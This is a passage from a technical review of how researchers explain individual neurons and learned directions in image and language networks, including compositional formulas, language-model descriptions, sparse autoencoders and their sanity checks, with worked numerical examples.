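To find out how much of a neuron's effect its strongest dataset examples account for, Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, set the channels of a ResNet-50 to zero one at a time. For each of 50,000 test photographs *x*, they measured how the network's accuracy and error changed, and combined the changes into one number, the impact *I*(*x*). The share of the impact that comes from the most strongly activating photographs is

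$$T(\beta) = \frac{\sum_{x\,\in\,\text{top }\beta} |I(x)|}{\sum_{\text{all }x} |I(x)|}$$

where *β* is the fraction of photographs included.

| Photographs with the highest activations | Average share of the impact |
|---|---|
| Top 15 (0.03%) | 0.26% |
| Top 100 (0.2%) | 1.5% |
| Top 2% | 10% |
| Top 10% | 31% |
| Top half | 77% |

Each of the top 15 photographs has almost nine times the impact of an average one, but 15 are too few to make up much of the total. The measure ignores whether a change helps or harms the network, so many tiny changes can add up to a large share. Even so, someone who looks only at the top 15 misses most of what the neuron does.

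Oikarinen and Weng also divided each neuron's activation range into eight equal parts and plotted which classes appear in each. Channel 136 in the network's last stage responds to snow and skiing at the top of its range and to dogs lower down. Single-label methods based on the top photographs missed the dogs. Channel 140 responds to birds throughout its range, but to different kinds at different activation levels. The photographs already had class labels, which makes the weaker activations easier to interpret. People without labels did much worse in the forced-choice tests when the photographs produced less extreme activations.

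The top examples also depend on the collection they come from. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, studied a language model that represents each sentence as 768 numbers, which they treated as neurons. Among questions from Quora, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. Among sentences from Wikipedia, they were about historical events and began with a date. In novels, they described characters taking a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of a case or pocket.

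Two annotators judged sets of ten sentences without knowing whether they were top examples or random ones. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets of top sentences for neurons, compared with 14% of the sets of random sentences. But they also found one in 82% of the sets of top sentences for random directions, so a clear theme among the top sentences is little evidence that the neuron has a meaning. Across four collections, each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns.

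Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion mainly to BERT placing similar sentences close together and each collection in its own region of activation space. The ten sentences furthest along any direction within one region therefore tend to resemble each other. The researchers also checked whether particular words became steadily more or less common as a neuron's activation rose. This happened for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs within a single collection, but for only 7.4% in both the novels and a set of Wikipedia passages.

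The illusion may be weaker in image networks than in BERT, whose 768 numbers don't come directly from an activation function that would make the neuron axes special. Still, a theme is easy to check against a second collection of photographs.

### Formulas made of concepts

Network Dissection labels a neuron with the single concept whose annotated regions best overlap the regions where the neuron is most active. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) extends this to formulas that join concepts with AND, OR and NOT. There are too many formulas to try them all, so the search keeps the ten best, tries adding another concept to each, and again keeps the ten best.

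In a ResNet-18 trained on scenes, Network Dissection labelled neuron 106 "bullring", with an overlap score of 0.05. The best formula with three concepts scored 0.12, and the best with ten scored 0.17. The ten-concept formula includes pitches, tennis courts and baseball fields but excludes football fields, so the neuron seems to detect most kinds of sports ground. The average score for the last convolutional layer rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with ten.

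Even the higher average, 0.099, is a low overlap score, because two regions of equal size with that score each cover only 18% of the other. The formulas also describe only the top 0.5% of each neuron's activations, so they could miss a second role like the one channel 136 has for dogs.

Mu and Andreas inspected 128 randomly chosen neurons together with their formulas. They judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination of concepts and that 31% responded to at least some unrelated ones. Of the 88 meaningful neurons, 50 had formulas whose words belong together, such as kinds of tower, and ten detected a special case, such as water that isn't blue. The other 28 responded to regions that look alike, even though the words in their formulas seem unrelated. For example, "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" describes a neuron that detects vertical rails, which the dataset has no label for.

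A formula may also explain a neuron poorly because the search missed a better one. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, developed a search that is guaranteed to find the best formula of a given length among those built by adding one concept at a time and using each concept only once. Where labelled concepts overlapped, 10% to 40% of the formulas from the older search were not the best available. The new search is still limited to labelled concepts.

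#### Weighted sums

A logical formula is either true or false, whereas a neuron's activation can take many values. Oikarinen and Weng therefore describe a neuron by a weighted sum of concepts:

$$s(x) = \sum_i w_i\,P(c_i \mid x)$$

The method predicts a neuron's activation on photograph *x*, written *s*(*x*), as a weighted sum of the probabilities *P*(*c*<sub>i</sub> | *x*) that *x* contains each concept *c*<sub>i</sub>. One explanation begins with 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled. The probabilities come either from class labels or from SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP. The method learns the weights from 70% of the photographs and keeps at most ten concepts per neuron.

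To test the explanations, they predicted activations for photographs the method hadn't used, with a different SigLIP model estimating the probabilities. They then correlated the predicted activations with the actual ones.

| Network | Best single-label method | Weighted sum, class labels | Weighted sum, SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| ResNet-18 (scenes) | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.44 |
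| VGG-16 (small photographs) | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| ViT-L/32 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.22 |

For ResNet-50, the weighted sum doubled the correlation. The squared correlation, which is the share of the variation that a straight-line prediction can account for, therefore rose from about 3.5% to 14%. Some of the gain may come from fitting the whole range of activations, since the single-label methods focus on the highest ones, so the comparison doesn't show how much the extra concepts contributed by themselves.

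Oikarinen and Weng also replaced a neuron's activations with the predicted ones and measured how this affected the network's error *L*:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{\sum_x |L_{pred}(x) - L(x)|}{\sum_x |L_{mean}(x) - L(x)|}$$

In the denominator, the neuron outputs its average activation for every photograph. A score of 1 means the predictions are perfect, and 0 means they are no better than the constant average. The SigLIP version scored only 0.07, meaning its predictions removed 7% of the disturbance that the constant average caused. None of the single-label methods scored above 0.022.

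Both tests covered every neuron in the layer, so these averages include any neurons with unreadable optimised images. Oikarinen and Weng don't give separate results for the worst-explained neurons.

### Descriptions in words

In 2023, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues had GPT-4 explain every neuron in GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The process had three steps:

1. GPT-4 received text excerpts that strongly activated a neuron and wrote a short description of what they had in common.
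2. Using only the description, GPT-4 predicted the neuron's activation for each part of some other excerpts.
3. The researchers scored the description by how well the predictions matched the real activations.

OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* reports that just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons (about 0.3%) had descriptions that scored at least 0.8. The "vast majority" of the descriptions scored poorly. Most of the well-explained neurons weren't very interesting, and GPT-4 didn't explain some interesting ones well. Scores improved when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its descriptions based on their activations.

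A score of 0.8 meant that the description accounted for most of a neuron's behaviour on its top examples, which is easier than predicting its activation on arbitrary text. Oikarinen and Weng note that most descriptions in the 2023 study scored very close to zero on randomly chosen text when scored by how well predicted activations could replace the real ones. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues found that even the most confident descriptions had high error rates. They also intervened on the neurons and found little or no evidence that the neurons carried the described concept in the model's computation.

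The study is three years old, and even then GPT-4 did worse than human explainers. GPT-4's low scores are therefore weak evidence that GPT-2's neurons have no good descriptions, and better evidence that one attempt based on the top examples isn't enough to explain most neurons.

#### A good label can predict little

*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026), a more recent method for image networks, tests its descriptions of a neuron and revises them. It starts with ten class labels, five that activate the neuron strongly and five chosen at random. In each of ten rounds, a language model proposes a new concept based on the earlier scores, an image generator makes five pictures of it, and the neuron's average activation on those pictures becomes the concept's score. The last round is a search for a broader concept behind the three that scored highest. For one neuron, the search moved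 from "pool table" to "weightlifting".

The study tested 100 neurons in a late layer of each of six networks. The descriptions had an average AUC of 0.95, where AUC is the chance that a picture of the described concept activates the neuron more than a control picture does. But the average correlations between the neurons' activations and how well each image matched the description ranged from only about 0.03 to 0.08.

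An example shows how both results can be true. Suppose a neuron outputs 1 for any dog and 0 for everything else, and a collection of 1,000 photographs has 100 dogs, only one of which is a beagle. The beagle activates the neuron more than the 900 photographs without dogs and ties with the other 99 dogs. If a tie counts as half, the description "beagle" has an AUC of 0.95. Its correlation with the neuron's activations is only 0.09, because the description does not cover the other 99 dogs that activate the neuron.

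*LINE* searches for the description with the highest average activation, so it performs activation maximisation over words instead of pixels. The resulting pictures are natural and easy to recognise, but a single highest-scoring concept can misrepresent a neuron much as a single optimised image can. Zaigrajew and colleagues partly address this by keeping every concept they tried with its score, which can reveal that a neuron responds to several unrelated things.

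### Agents that run experiments

MAIA, a system from 2024, gives a vision-language model tools for selecting, generating and editing photographs. *AnyBottle* (2026) describes how the agent designs and runs experiments before it settles on a description. This approach is promising for neurons that seem polysemantic. For example, an agent could edit photographs to test whether a neuron responds to a pattern that cats' eyes and car headlights share.

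The experiments cost more than a single guess. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) reports that testing MAIA with GPT-4o on 100 randomly selected neurons per network cost about $65 for a ResNet-50 and $116 for a vision transformer. The weighted sums take about four seconds of computing per neuron, after a one-time setup of about half an hour.

On the first attempt, the agent produced no description for about ten of the ResNet's neurons and 20 of the transformer's, so the researchers ran it on them again. These neurons may have lacked a clear theme, or the agent may have failed for technical reasons, such as faulty code. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models might fail less often.

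*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) adds a stage in which the agent tests its explanation on new images and starts another round of experiments if the explanation fails. The agent investigates which visual attributes a whole model relies on to recognise something such as a vase, so we don't know how much this stage would help with a difficult neuron.

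#### Select, hypothesise, verify

*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (March 2026) uses a fixed procedure instead of an agent. It groups the image patches that activate a neuron most, chooses two phrases for each group from a list, and generates images from each phrase. It then calculates the activation rate, which is the share of these images that activate the neuron more strongly than 99% of real photographs do. For one neuron, the activation rate was 0.98 for "curly dense coat" but only 0.26 for "small round beards", although both phrases seemed to fit the photographs that activated the neuron most.

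The average activation rate for a ResNet-50 was 86%, compared with 58% for the best older method. However, the procedure leaves out many difficult cases. It accepts a neuron only if its activation at the 99th percentile is more than ten times its median. Later it discards every phrase whose activation rate is below the average and recalculates the average from the rest. For example, if five phrases had rates of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1, their average would be 0.6, but discarding the last two would raise it to 0.87.

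Without this last step, the average for the ResNet-50 was 73%. That is a fairer comparison with the older methods, but it still leaves out the neurons that failed the first test, and the paper doesn't report how many did. It suggests that these neurons may be redundant, but a neuron whose activation varies gradually over many images would also fail and could still be useful to the network.

### Monkey neurons described in language

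Neuroscientists have a similar problem with real neurons, whose weights they can't inspect. In *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026) described neurons in areas V1 and V4 of the macaque visual cortex. V1 processes simple features such as edges, while V4 responds to more complex shapes and textures. They used "digital twins", networks trained to predict how the recorded neurons respond to images.

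For each neuron, the researchers ran 1.2 million photographs through the digital twin and selected the 15 with the highest predicted responses. If the neuron's responses varied gradually instead of being rare and strong, they also selected the 15 with the lowest. A language model captioned every selected photograph in detail and then summarised what the captions in each set had in common. An image generator made new pictures from each summary, and the researchers shifted, turned and resized these to find the version with the most extreme predicted response.

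A description passed if at least one picture produced a response in the top 5% of the neuron's responses to photographs, or in the bottom 5% if it described what suppresses the neuron. As a control, the researchers shifted, rotated and resized random photographs in the same way.

| Area and type of description | Neurons | Passed | Passed with random photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4, what activates the neuron | 205 | 96.1% | 8.8% |
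| V4, what suppresses it | 166 | 97.6% | 13.3% |
| V1, what activates the neuron | 438 | 96.1% | 8.1% |
| V1, what suppresses it | 343 | 56.6% | 23.5% |

The descriptions contain information about the neurons, since random photographs did far worse. When the researchers required a response in the top 1%, 84.4% of the V4 neurons and 80.6% of the V1 neurons still passed. Descriptions of what suppresses V1 neurons did worst, failing for 149 of 343.

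These results are less encouraging for hard neurons than they look. Lad and colleagues kept only the neurons whose responses the digital twins predicted well, 84% of those recorded in V1 and 52% in V4. The excluded neurons may include many of the hardest to describe. The researchers also tested the pictures only on the digital twins, not on live monkeys.

The V4 twins are built on an adversarially trained ResNet-50, which might favour features people can describe. The study doesn't test this, though Lad and colleagues acknowledge that the captioning model, the image generator and the twins may share biases. The random photographs control for some of these biases, but they don't show whether the descriptions would work for images very different from ImageNet photographs.

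In the suppression results, the photographs that produced the lowest responses had as clear a theme as those that produced the highest, at least for neurons whose responses varied gradually. An artificial neuron of this kind might be easier to describe from the images that activate it least than from those that activate it most. Such a neuron could easily fail the selection test in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, because its median activation may be fairly high.

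### What feeds the neuron and what it drives

The methods so far relate a neuron's activation to the input image or text. But a neuron with activation function ReLU also has an exact formula in terms of the layer before it:

$$a = \text{ReLU}\Big(b + \sum_i w_i a_i\Big)$$

If people know what the earlier neurons detect, the largest products *w*<sub>i</sub>*a*<sub>i</sub> show which of these features activate the neuron and which suppress it. When the features are simple, this can explain a neuron well enough to build a copy by hand, as with curve detectors. But in a deeper layer, a filter that covers 3 by 3 positions in 512 channels has 4,608 weights, and many of the earlier neurons may be unreadable too, so they would also need explaining.

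A neuron's effect on the output is easiest to find in the last layer before the output, because each weight there connects the neuron directly to a class. Mu and Andreas studied a network that decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Neuron 870 tends to be active when the first sentence mentions a man and the second doesn't. Its weights are 0.040 for "contradicts" and −0.046 for "follows". An activation of 30 therefore adds 1.2 to the score for "contradicts" and subtracts 1.38 from the score for "follows", which multiplies the odds of "contradicts" against "follows" by about 13.

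We can use the same calculation to find how a neuron affects the answer even when we can't describe what activates it. Mu and Andreas call neuron 473 in this network "unclear". Its weights are −0.050 for "contradicts" and 0.020 for "follows", so an activation of 30 multiplies the odds of "follows" over "contradicts" by about 8.

The connections can also distinguish between neurons that respond to the same thing. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that is active at every full stop. It might help the model capitalise the next word or count sentences. A description of what activates the neuron would be the same in both cases. For channel 136 of the ResNet-50, the weights could show whether the network uses the channel's weaker response to dogs to recognise breeds or that response has little effect.

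People can test such an explanation by changing the input or deleting the neuron. Mu and Andreas targeted particular neurons by pasting words or image patches into inputs, which changed the network's answers in predictable ways. In *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, deleting a neuron that responds to cats' eyes mainly reduced accuracy for cats and related animals. These tests involved neurons that already had good descriptions, although deleting a neuron doesn't require a description.

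A neuron that is easy to explain isn't necessarily more useful. In the image network that Mu and Andreas studied, the classifier tended to be more accurate when neurons with better formulas were active (a correlation of 0.31). In the sentence network, the correlation was −0.60, because the most easily explained neurons often relied on crude shortcuts such as counting shared words.

### A long description or none

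Some neurons that nobody can describe in a phrase may have an accurate but long description. One way to test this is to add concepts gradually and see how the score changes. Neuron 106's overlap score more than tripled as its formula grew from one concept to ten. For most neurons in that image network, however, further concepts added little, although the scores were still low. Mu and Andreas think the unexplained part could be noise, errors in the neuron's responses or concepts missing from the labels. In the sentence network, scores were still rising with formulas of more than 30 terms, so some of those neurons may well have long descriptions.

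A longer formula isn't necessarily a better explanation, because with enough terms it could simply list the images in a dataset. It therefore has to predict activations for new images. It also has to do better than a trivial description. If a neuron is active for 60% of all inputs, a formula that is true of every input gets an overlap score of 0.6. Neuron 473 has a score of 0.586, far above those of the neurons that Mu and Andreas consider well explained, but its formula fits a large share of ordinary sentence pairs. It requires a noun in the first sentence and excludes a few words, such as "sleeping" and "nobody", from the second.

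Other neurons have a short description that isn't in words. Lad and colleagues point out that Gabor functions describe V1 neurons well. With *x* measured across the stripes and *y* along them, such a function has the form

$$g(x,y) = e^{-(x^2+y^2)/2\sigma^2}\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi x}{\lambda} + \psi\right)$$

This is a patch of stripes that fades towards the edges. The number *σ* sets the size of the patch, *λ* the width of the stripes and *ψ* their position within the patch. Three more numbers give the patch's location and angle. A phrase such as "fine diagonal stripes" is much less precise, which may be one reason verbal descriptions of what suppresses V1 neurons often failed. An artificial neuron could likewise have a simple formula but no good verbal description.

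The weights that compute an artificial neuron's activation describe it completely, but they can run to millions of numbers, so people need a shorter description that still predicts what the neuron does. The weighted sums in Oikarinen and Weng's study use at most ten concepts, so a low score could mean that a neuron needs more concepts, that the right ones are missing from the candidate list, or that its response isn't a sum of concepts.

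## Explaining directions instead of neurons

A neuron that responds to digital clocks and to cauliflowers is hard to describe well in one phrase, but each response might have a good short description. Researchers have tried to divide such a neuron's response into parts and explain each part separately. A more radical approach is to first look for directions in the layer's activation space that people can interpret, and then describe each neuron as a mixture of those directions.

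### Sorting photographs by what drives the neuron

Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, assume that each meaning of a polysemantic neuron has its own circuit, a group of connected neurons in earlier layers that detects it. Their method sorts photographs by circuit:

1. Collect the 100 photographs that activate the neuron most.
2. For each photograph, estimate how much every neuron *i* in the previous layer contributed to the activation *a*:

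$$R_i = a_i\,\frac{\partial a}{\partial a_i}$$

3. Treat each photograph's list of contributions as a point, and divide the points into two clusters.
4. Call each cluster a "virtual neuron". A new photograph belongs to the cluster whose centre is closest to its own list of contributions.

To see why the method uses contributions instead of plain activations, suppose a neuron has weights of 2 on a fur detector, 2 on a grid detector and 0 on a sky detector.

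| Photograph | Activations (fur, grid, sky) | Contributions |
|---|---|---|
| Dog outdoors | 3, 0, 5 | 6, 0, 0 |
| Dog indoors | 3, 0, 0 | 6, 0, 0 |
| Maze outdoors | 0, 3, 5 | 0, 6, 0 |

The outdoor dog's activations are closer to the maze's (a distance of 4.24) than to the other dog's (5), because both outdoor pictures contain sky. The sky does not affect the contributions, so they are identical for the two dogs and far from the maze's.

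Dreyer and colleagues applied the method to the second-to-last layer of three ResNets. It split one neuron's images into lipsticks and boars, and another's into printed letters and orcas. They then cropped each image to the relevant part and used CLIP to compare the crops. The clusters were more uniform and further apart than those from an older method that uses activations, and almost as good as clusters based on the appearance of the crops. The result held for two to five clusters.

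The study had no human participants, so it didn't measure how much more readable the parts are for people. Splitting any varied set of pictures by appearance also tends to make each half more uniform, whether or not the neuron has two meanings. When the researchers clustered the crops for ResNet-50 by appearance, most of its 2,048 neurons improved somewhat, but only a few hundred improved a lot, and these are the better candidates for polysemantic neurons.

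CLIP can also separate images that activate a neuron for the same reason. One neuron seemed to respond to triangular shapes, which occur in both toy windmills and dogs' ears. CLIP put the dogs and the windmills in separate clusters, although the neuron probably detects one pattern in both. Dreyer and colleagues ask whether the aim should be to separate things that look different to people or things that differ for the network. To explain a neuron, the aim should surely be to separate things that differ for the network, but a score based on CLIP mainly measures whether things look different to people.

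### Rewriting one channel as three

A virtual neuron is only a way to sort photographs. The network contains no such unit, so there is no new activation to maximise and no new optimised image. *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* solves this by rewiring the network without changing its output.

The method first looks for channels that are relevant to two classes. A channel is relevant to a class if it supplies more than 3% of the layer's total contribution to the class score in over 75% of the class's training images. Two classes might share a channel because they share a feature, such as fur in two breeds of dog, so the method then compares which channels in the previous layer drive the response to each class. It averages these contributions over each class's images and computes the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is 1 if they have the same proportions.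 If the similarity is below 0.5, the channel counts as polysemantic.

Next, the method sorts the channel's incoming connections into those that matter mainly for the first class, those that matter mainly for the second, and the rest. Let *P*, *Q* and *S* be the total input that arrives through each set. The original channel receives *P* + *Q* + *S*. Three new channels replace it:

$$d_1 = P + S, \qquad d_2 = Q + S, \qquad r = S$$

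The shared input now appears in both *d*<sub>1</sub> and *d*<sub>2</sub>, so the next step subtracts *r* once:

$$d_1 + d_2 - r = P + Q + S$$

For a photograph of a clock with *P* = 8, *Q* = 0 and *S* = 1, the new channels have activations of 9, 1 and 1, and the total is 9 as before.

The test used the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-50, where channel 1660 responds to digital clocks and cauliflowers. The two lists of contributions have a similarity of 0.47. With MACO, the channel's optimised image contained cauliflower patterns and parts of clocks. The images for the two new channels separated the concepts more clearly, though the clock image still had faint traces of cauliflower.

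Across all the channels that met the criteria, the researchers compared the new activations with the original ones on images they hadn't used for the split. For the first concept, the matching channel reached 114% of the original activation and the other −9%. For the second, the figures were 125% and −21%. The third channel stayed close to zero. The percentages add up to 105% for the first concept and 104% for the second, although an exact rewrite should give 100%, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

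These numbers show that the split separates the two classes, but the researchers didn't ask anyone to judge whether the new images were more readable. The method handles two concepts at a time, relies on class labels and uses hand-picked thresholds. It would miss a channel whose second meaning doesn't matter strongly to any class. For the channels it covers, it comes closest to what someone with a jumbled optimised image would want, because it provides a separate picture for each meaning without changing the network's computation.

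### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder doesn't need class labels and treats the whole layer at once. It is a small second network that learns to rewrite the layer's list of activations *x* as a sum of a few directions:

$$x \approx \hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

Each *d*<sub>i</sub> is a learned direction, and the non-negative number *f*<sub>i</sub>(*x*) is its strength for a given image. The pair is usually called a feature, and the full set of directions a dictionary. The constant *b* is the same for every image. The network's encoder computes the strengths, and its decoder adds up the directions.

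In the simplest version, training minimises

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the sparsity penalty, which favours explanations with few active features. A larger *λ* means fewer active features and more error. Newer versions drop the penalty and keep only the *K* strongest features.

The earlier example with cats and cars shows why sparsity can lead to meaningful directions. In the distributed code, neurons A and B have activations (3, 3) for a cat and (3, −3) for a car. A dictionary that uses the neurons' own axes needs two features per picture, each with a strength of 3, for a total of 6. A dictionary with the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) needs one feature per picture, with a strength of 4.24. Both dictionaries reconstruct the activations perfectly, but the second, which has one direction for cats and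 one for cars, has a lower penalty.

The penalty also makes the reconstruction too weak, even when the direction is correct. For the cat picture, training would minimise (4.24 − *f*)² + *λf*, which gives *f* = 4.24 − *λ*/2. With *λ* = 1, the strength is 3.74 instead of 4.24.

We can now write the activation of any single neuron *j* as

$$x_j = b_j + \sum_i d_{ij}\,f_i(x) + e_j$$

where *d*<sub>ij</sub> is the weight of neuron *j* in direction *i*, and *e*<sub>j</sub> is whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. For neuron A, this is 0.71 times the strength of "cat" plus 0.71 times the strength of "car". The formula turns an unreadable neuron into a list of features with weights.

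### Features and neurons in image networks

In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Liv Gorton trained sparse autoencoders on five early layers of the network, with two to eight times as many features as neurons. Earlier researchers could not categorise neuron 44 in one of these layers. The autoencoder divided the neuron's response into brightness gradients at several angles, colour contrasts and complex striped patterns. Another neuron responded to boundaries, but more strongly to those with fur on one side. The autoencoder separated a general boundary detector from one for fur.

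A third neuron responded to curves at two very different angles. The autoencoder described it mainly with two single-curve features, but also with a feature that responded to both curves. Gorton suspected that the double-curve feature was a mistake, so she trained two more autoencoders with a higher sparsity penalty. That feature became weaker and the single-curve features became stronger. This supports her suspicion, but it also shows that how a neuron is broken down into features depends on a setting the researcher chooses. Gorton presents these cases as examples and doesn't claim to have tested the pattern systematically.

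Researchers can also miss features by looking in too small a part of the network. Gorton first trained autoencoders on single branches of InceptionV1's layers, and later found that many features are spread over several branches. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) also reports examples of superposition across layers.

For a comparison with numbers, Pach and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, measured how similar the images that activate a unit are to one another. They rescaled each unit's activations so that the lowest became 0 and the highest 1. The score is then an average over pairs of images *n* and *m*,

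$$MS = \frac{\sum_{n\neq m} \tilde a_n \tilde a_m\, s_{nm}}{\sum_{n\neq m} \tilde a_n \tilde a_m}$$

where *s*<sub>nm</sub> is the similarity of the two images according to another vision model, and the rescaled activations *ã* serve as weights. (The paper divides by the number of pairs, but scores close to 1 for units that are rarely active only make sense as a weighted average.)

In the last layer of a CLIP model, the original neurons had an average score of 0.0135, while the features of an autoencoder with four times as many units averaged 0.23. Using a different vision model to measure similarity gave averages of 0.48 and 0.62, so the size of the gap depends heavily on which model is used.

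The gap is also weaker evidence about readability than it seems. The original neurons' activations can be positive or negative, so an ordinary image falls near the middle of the rescaled range and still gets considerable weight. The score is then close to the average similarity of any two images, whatever the neuron's strongest images have in common. This would explain why the neurons' scores are almost identical, with a standard deviation of only 0.0002. A sparse feature is zero for most images, so those images get no weight. Much of the improvement may simply reflect that the features are rarely active. The neurons also come from parts of the network where no activation function acts on them individually, so there was little reason to expect them to be readable.

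In a study of 1,000 pairs of units, 71 people judged which unit's 16 most strongly activating images were more alike and more focused on the same thing. The majority agreed with the score in 79% of cases. Agreement rose from 56% when the two scores differed by less than 0.1 to above 90% for the largest differences. This makes the score a more credible measure of how alike a unit's top images look. However, Pach and colleagues don't report how often people preferred the autoencoder's features to the original neurons.

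The pilot in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* compared neurons and learned directions more directly, using images made by the same diffusion method. On the scale from 1 to 4, GPT-5.4 rated neurons 2.24 on average and learned directions 2.90. The blind comparison in the 2025 transformer study also favoured features over neurons, so the evidence that directions are more readable is reasonably good. The size of the advantage is much less certain, because the pilot had one automatic rater and the transformer study used photographs.

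Some of the features may still have more than one meaning. For one direction in the diffusion study, weakly activating images showed green surfaces with lines like those of a tennis court, often without a ball, while strongly activating images consistently contained a tennis ball. Someone who saw only the strongest images would call the feature "tennis ball" and miss the court, a mistake people also make with neurons.

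### What the list leaves out

The error term *e*<sub>j</sub> is often large. Pach and colleagues varied the number of features that could be active for each image, again for CLIP's last layer:

| Active features per image | Variation reconstructed | Average similarity score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.3% | 0.37 |
| 10 | 60.6% | 0.19 |
| 20 | 66.8% | 0.16 |
| 50 | 74.9% | 0.07 |

The autoencoder that reconstructs the most variation has the lowest similarity score. With 20 active features, a third of the variation is missing from the explanation. These figures are for the whole layer, and the missing variation may not be spread evenly across neurons. The autoencoder may reconstruct a neuron that people can't interpret especially badly, so anyone using the method to explain a particular neuron should report the error for that neuron.

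Enlarging the dictionary improves reconstruction but eventually lowers the average similarity score. Increasing the number of features from one per neuron to 64 per neuron raised the share of variation reconstructed from 66.8% to 78.2%. The average similarity score peaked at 0.23 with four features per neuron, then fell to 0.13 with 64. The largest dictionaries still contained the most high-scoring features, but these made up a smaller share of the total, so no dictionary size is obviously correct.

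#### A test with known answers

A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct its input well while using the wrong features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* with artificial data whose true features they knew. They created 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each data point from about 20 of them. They then trained four kinds of sparse autoencoder on the data, giving each the correct number of features and sparsity.

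When all the directions were equally common, three of the four kinds reconstructed about 67% of the variation but found almost none of the directions. One kind matched only 3 of the 3,200 directions with a cosine similarity above 0.8. The fourth kind, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of features for each data point, recovered 99.9%.

Real features are probably not equally common, so the researchers also made some directions much rarer than others. All four kinds now reconstructed about 71% of the variation. TopK found 43% of the directions and the others 7% to 9%, almost exclusively the most frequent ones. If this carries over to image networks, the list for a neuron would tend to leave out its rare meanings. These can still appear in an optimised image, as the pentagon example showed, so the list might not explain the part of the image that puzzles people.

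The artificial features were independent, unlike real ones. Korznikov and colleagues argue that more realistic data would make the task harder. That seems likely, but TopK's near-perfect result in the first test shows that failure isn't inevitable and that the autoencoder's design matters a great deal.

The features an autoencoder learns can also depend on the random values it starts training from. Korznikov and colleagues cite several studies that found autoencoders sensitive to their settings and starting values, including one whose title states that autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features. Two researchers could therefore decompose the same neuron into different lists of features. If both lists predicted the neuron's activation equally well, there would be little reason to regard either as the true one.

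### Readable features from random parts

Directions that barely move from their random starting values can do almost as well as trained ones on common tests. Korznikov and colleagues examined this in the language model Gemma-2-2B. In one condition, they forced every direction to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting value.

| Test | Fully trained | Kept near random start |
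|---|---|---|
| Share of variation reconstructed | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of predictions from a feature's description | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Accuracy of one feature at identifying a concept | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Success at changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

In the second test, a language model wrote the descriptions and made the predictions, as in the GPT-2 study, and guessing would score 0.5.

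A direction kept near its random start can still change a good deal, which makes the similar scores less surprising. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its start can also have a similarity of 0.6 to a direction at right angles to that start, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. That is far above the similarity of about 0.02 typical of two random directions in Gemma's layer, which has 2,304 dimensions. The constrained directions could therefore point quite strongly towards real features.

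The more severe conditions support this reading. When the researchers fixed the directions, one kind of autoencoder reconstructed only 58% of the variation, compared with 85% after full training. When they instead fixed the encoder, which largely determines what activates each feature, only about 30% of the features had a description with an accuracy above 0.7. For fully trained features, the average accuracy was 0.90. Readability depends mainly on what activates a feature, so the fixed encoder is the more relevant comparison, and training clearly helped there.

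Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of current tests of sparse autoencoders (SAEs), "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". They recommend using the random versions as a minimum standard that a new autoencoder should clearly beat before anyone claims it has found real features.

#### Untrained networks

A related problem arises when the autoencoder is fully trained but the network it explains is not. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They compared the trained models with copies whose weights they replaced with random numbers. As a control, they fed a trained model random numbers in place of each word.

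The researchers scored automatic descriptions of 100 features from each autoencoder in a similar way. Descriptions for the random networks often scored about the same as those for the trained ones, especially in the larger models, while the control scored close to chance. This is probably because text itself contains sparse, readable patterns, such as particular words, and a random network preserves many of them.

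Heap and colleagues also measured whether each feature responded to one word or to many, and found a difference that did not show up in the readability scores. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect if they represented more abstract ideas, whereas in random networks the features in every layer responded to only one or a few words. The researchers also mention two earlier results that favour sparse autoencoders, one on chess-playing networks and one on small language models, in which the method did distinguish trained networks from random ones.

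We should therefore not dismiss a readable feature just because random networks have readable features too, since an autoencoder may correctly describe a simple pattern that an untrained network passes on. But anyone claiming that the network learned a neuron's parts should show that the same analysis of a randomised copy gives clearly different results. These experiments used language models, so the corresponding figures for optimised images are unknown.

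### Features that need more than one direction

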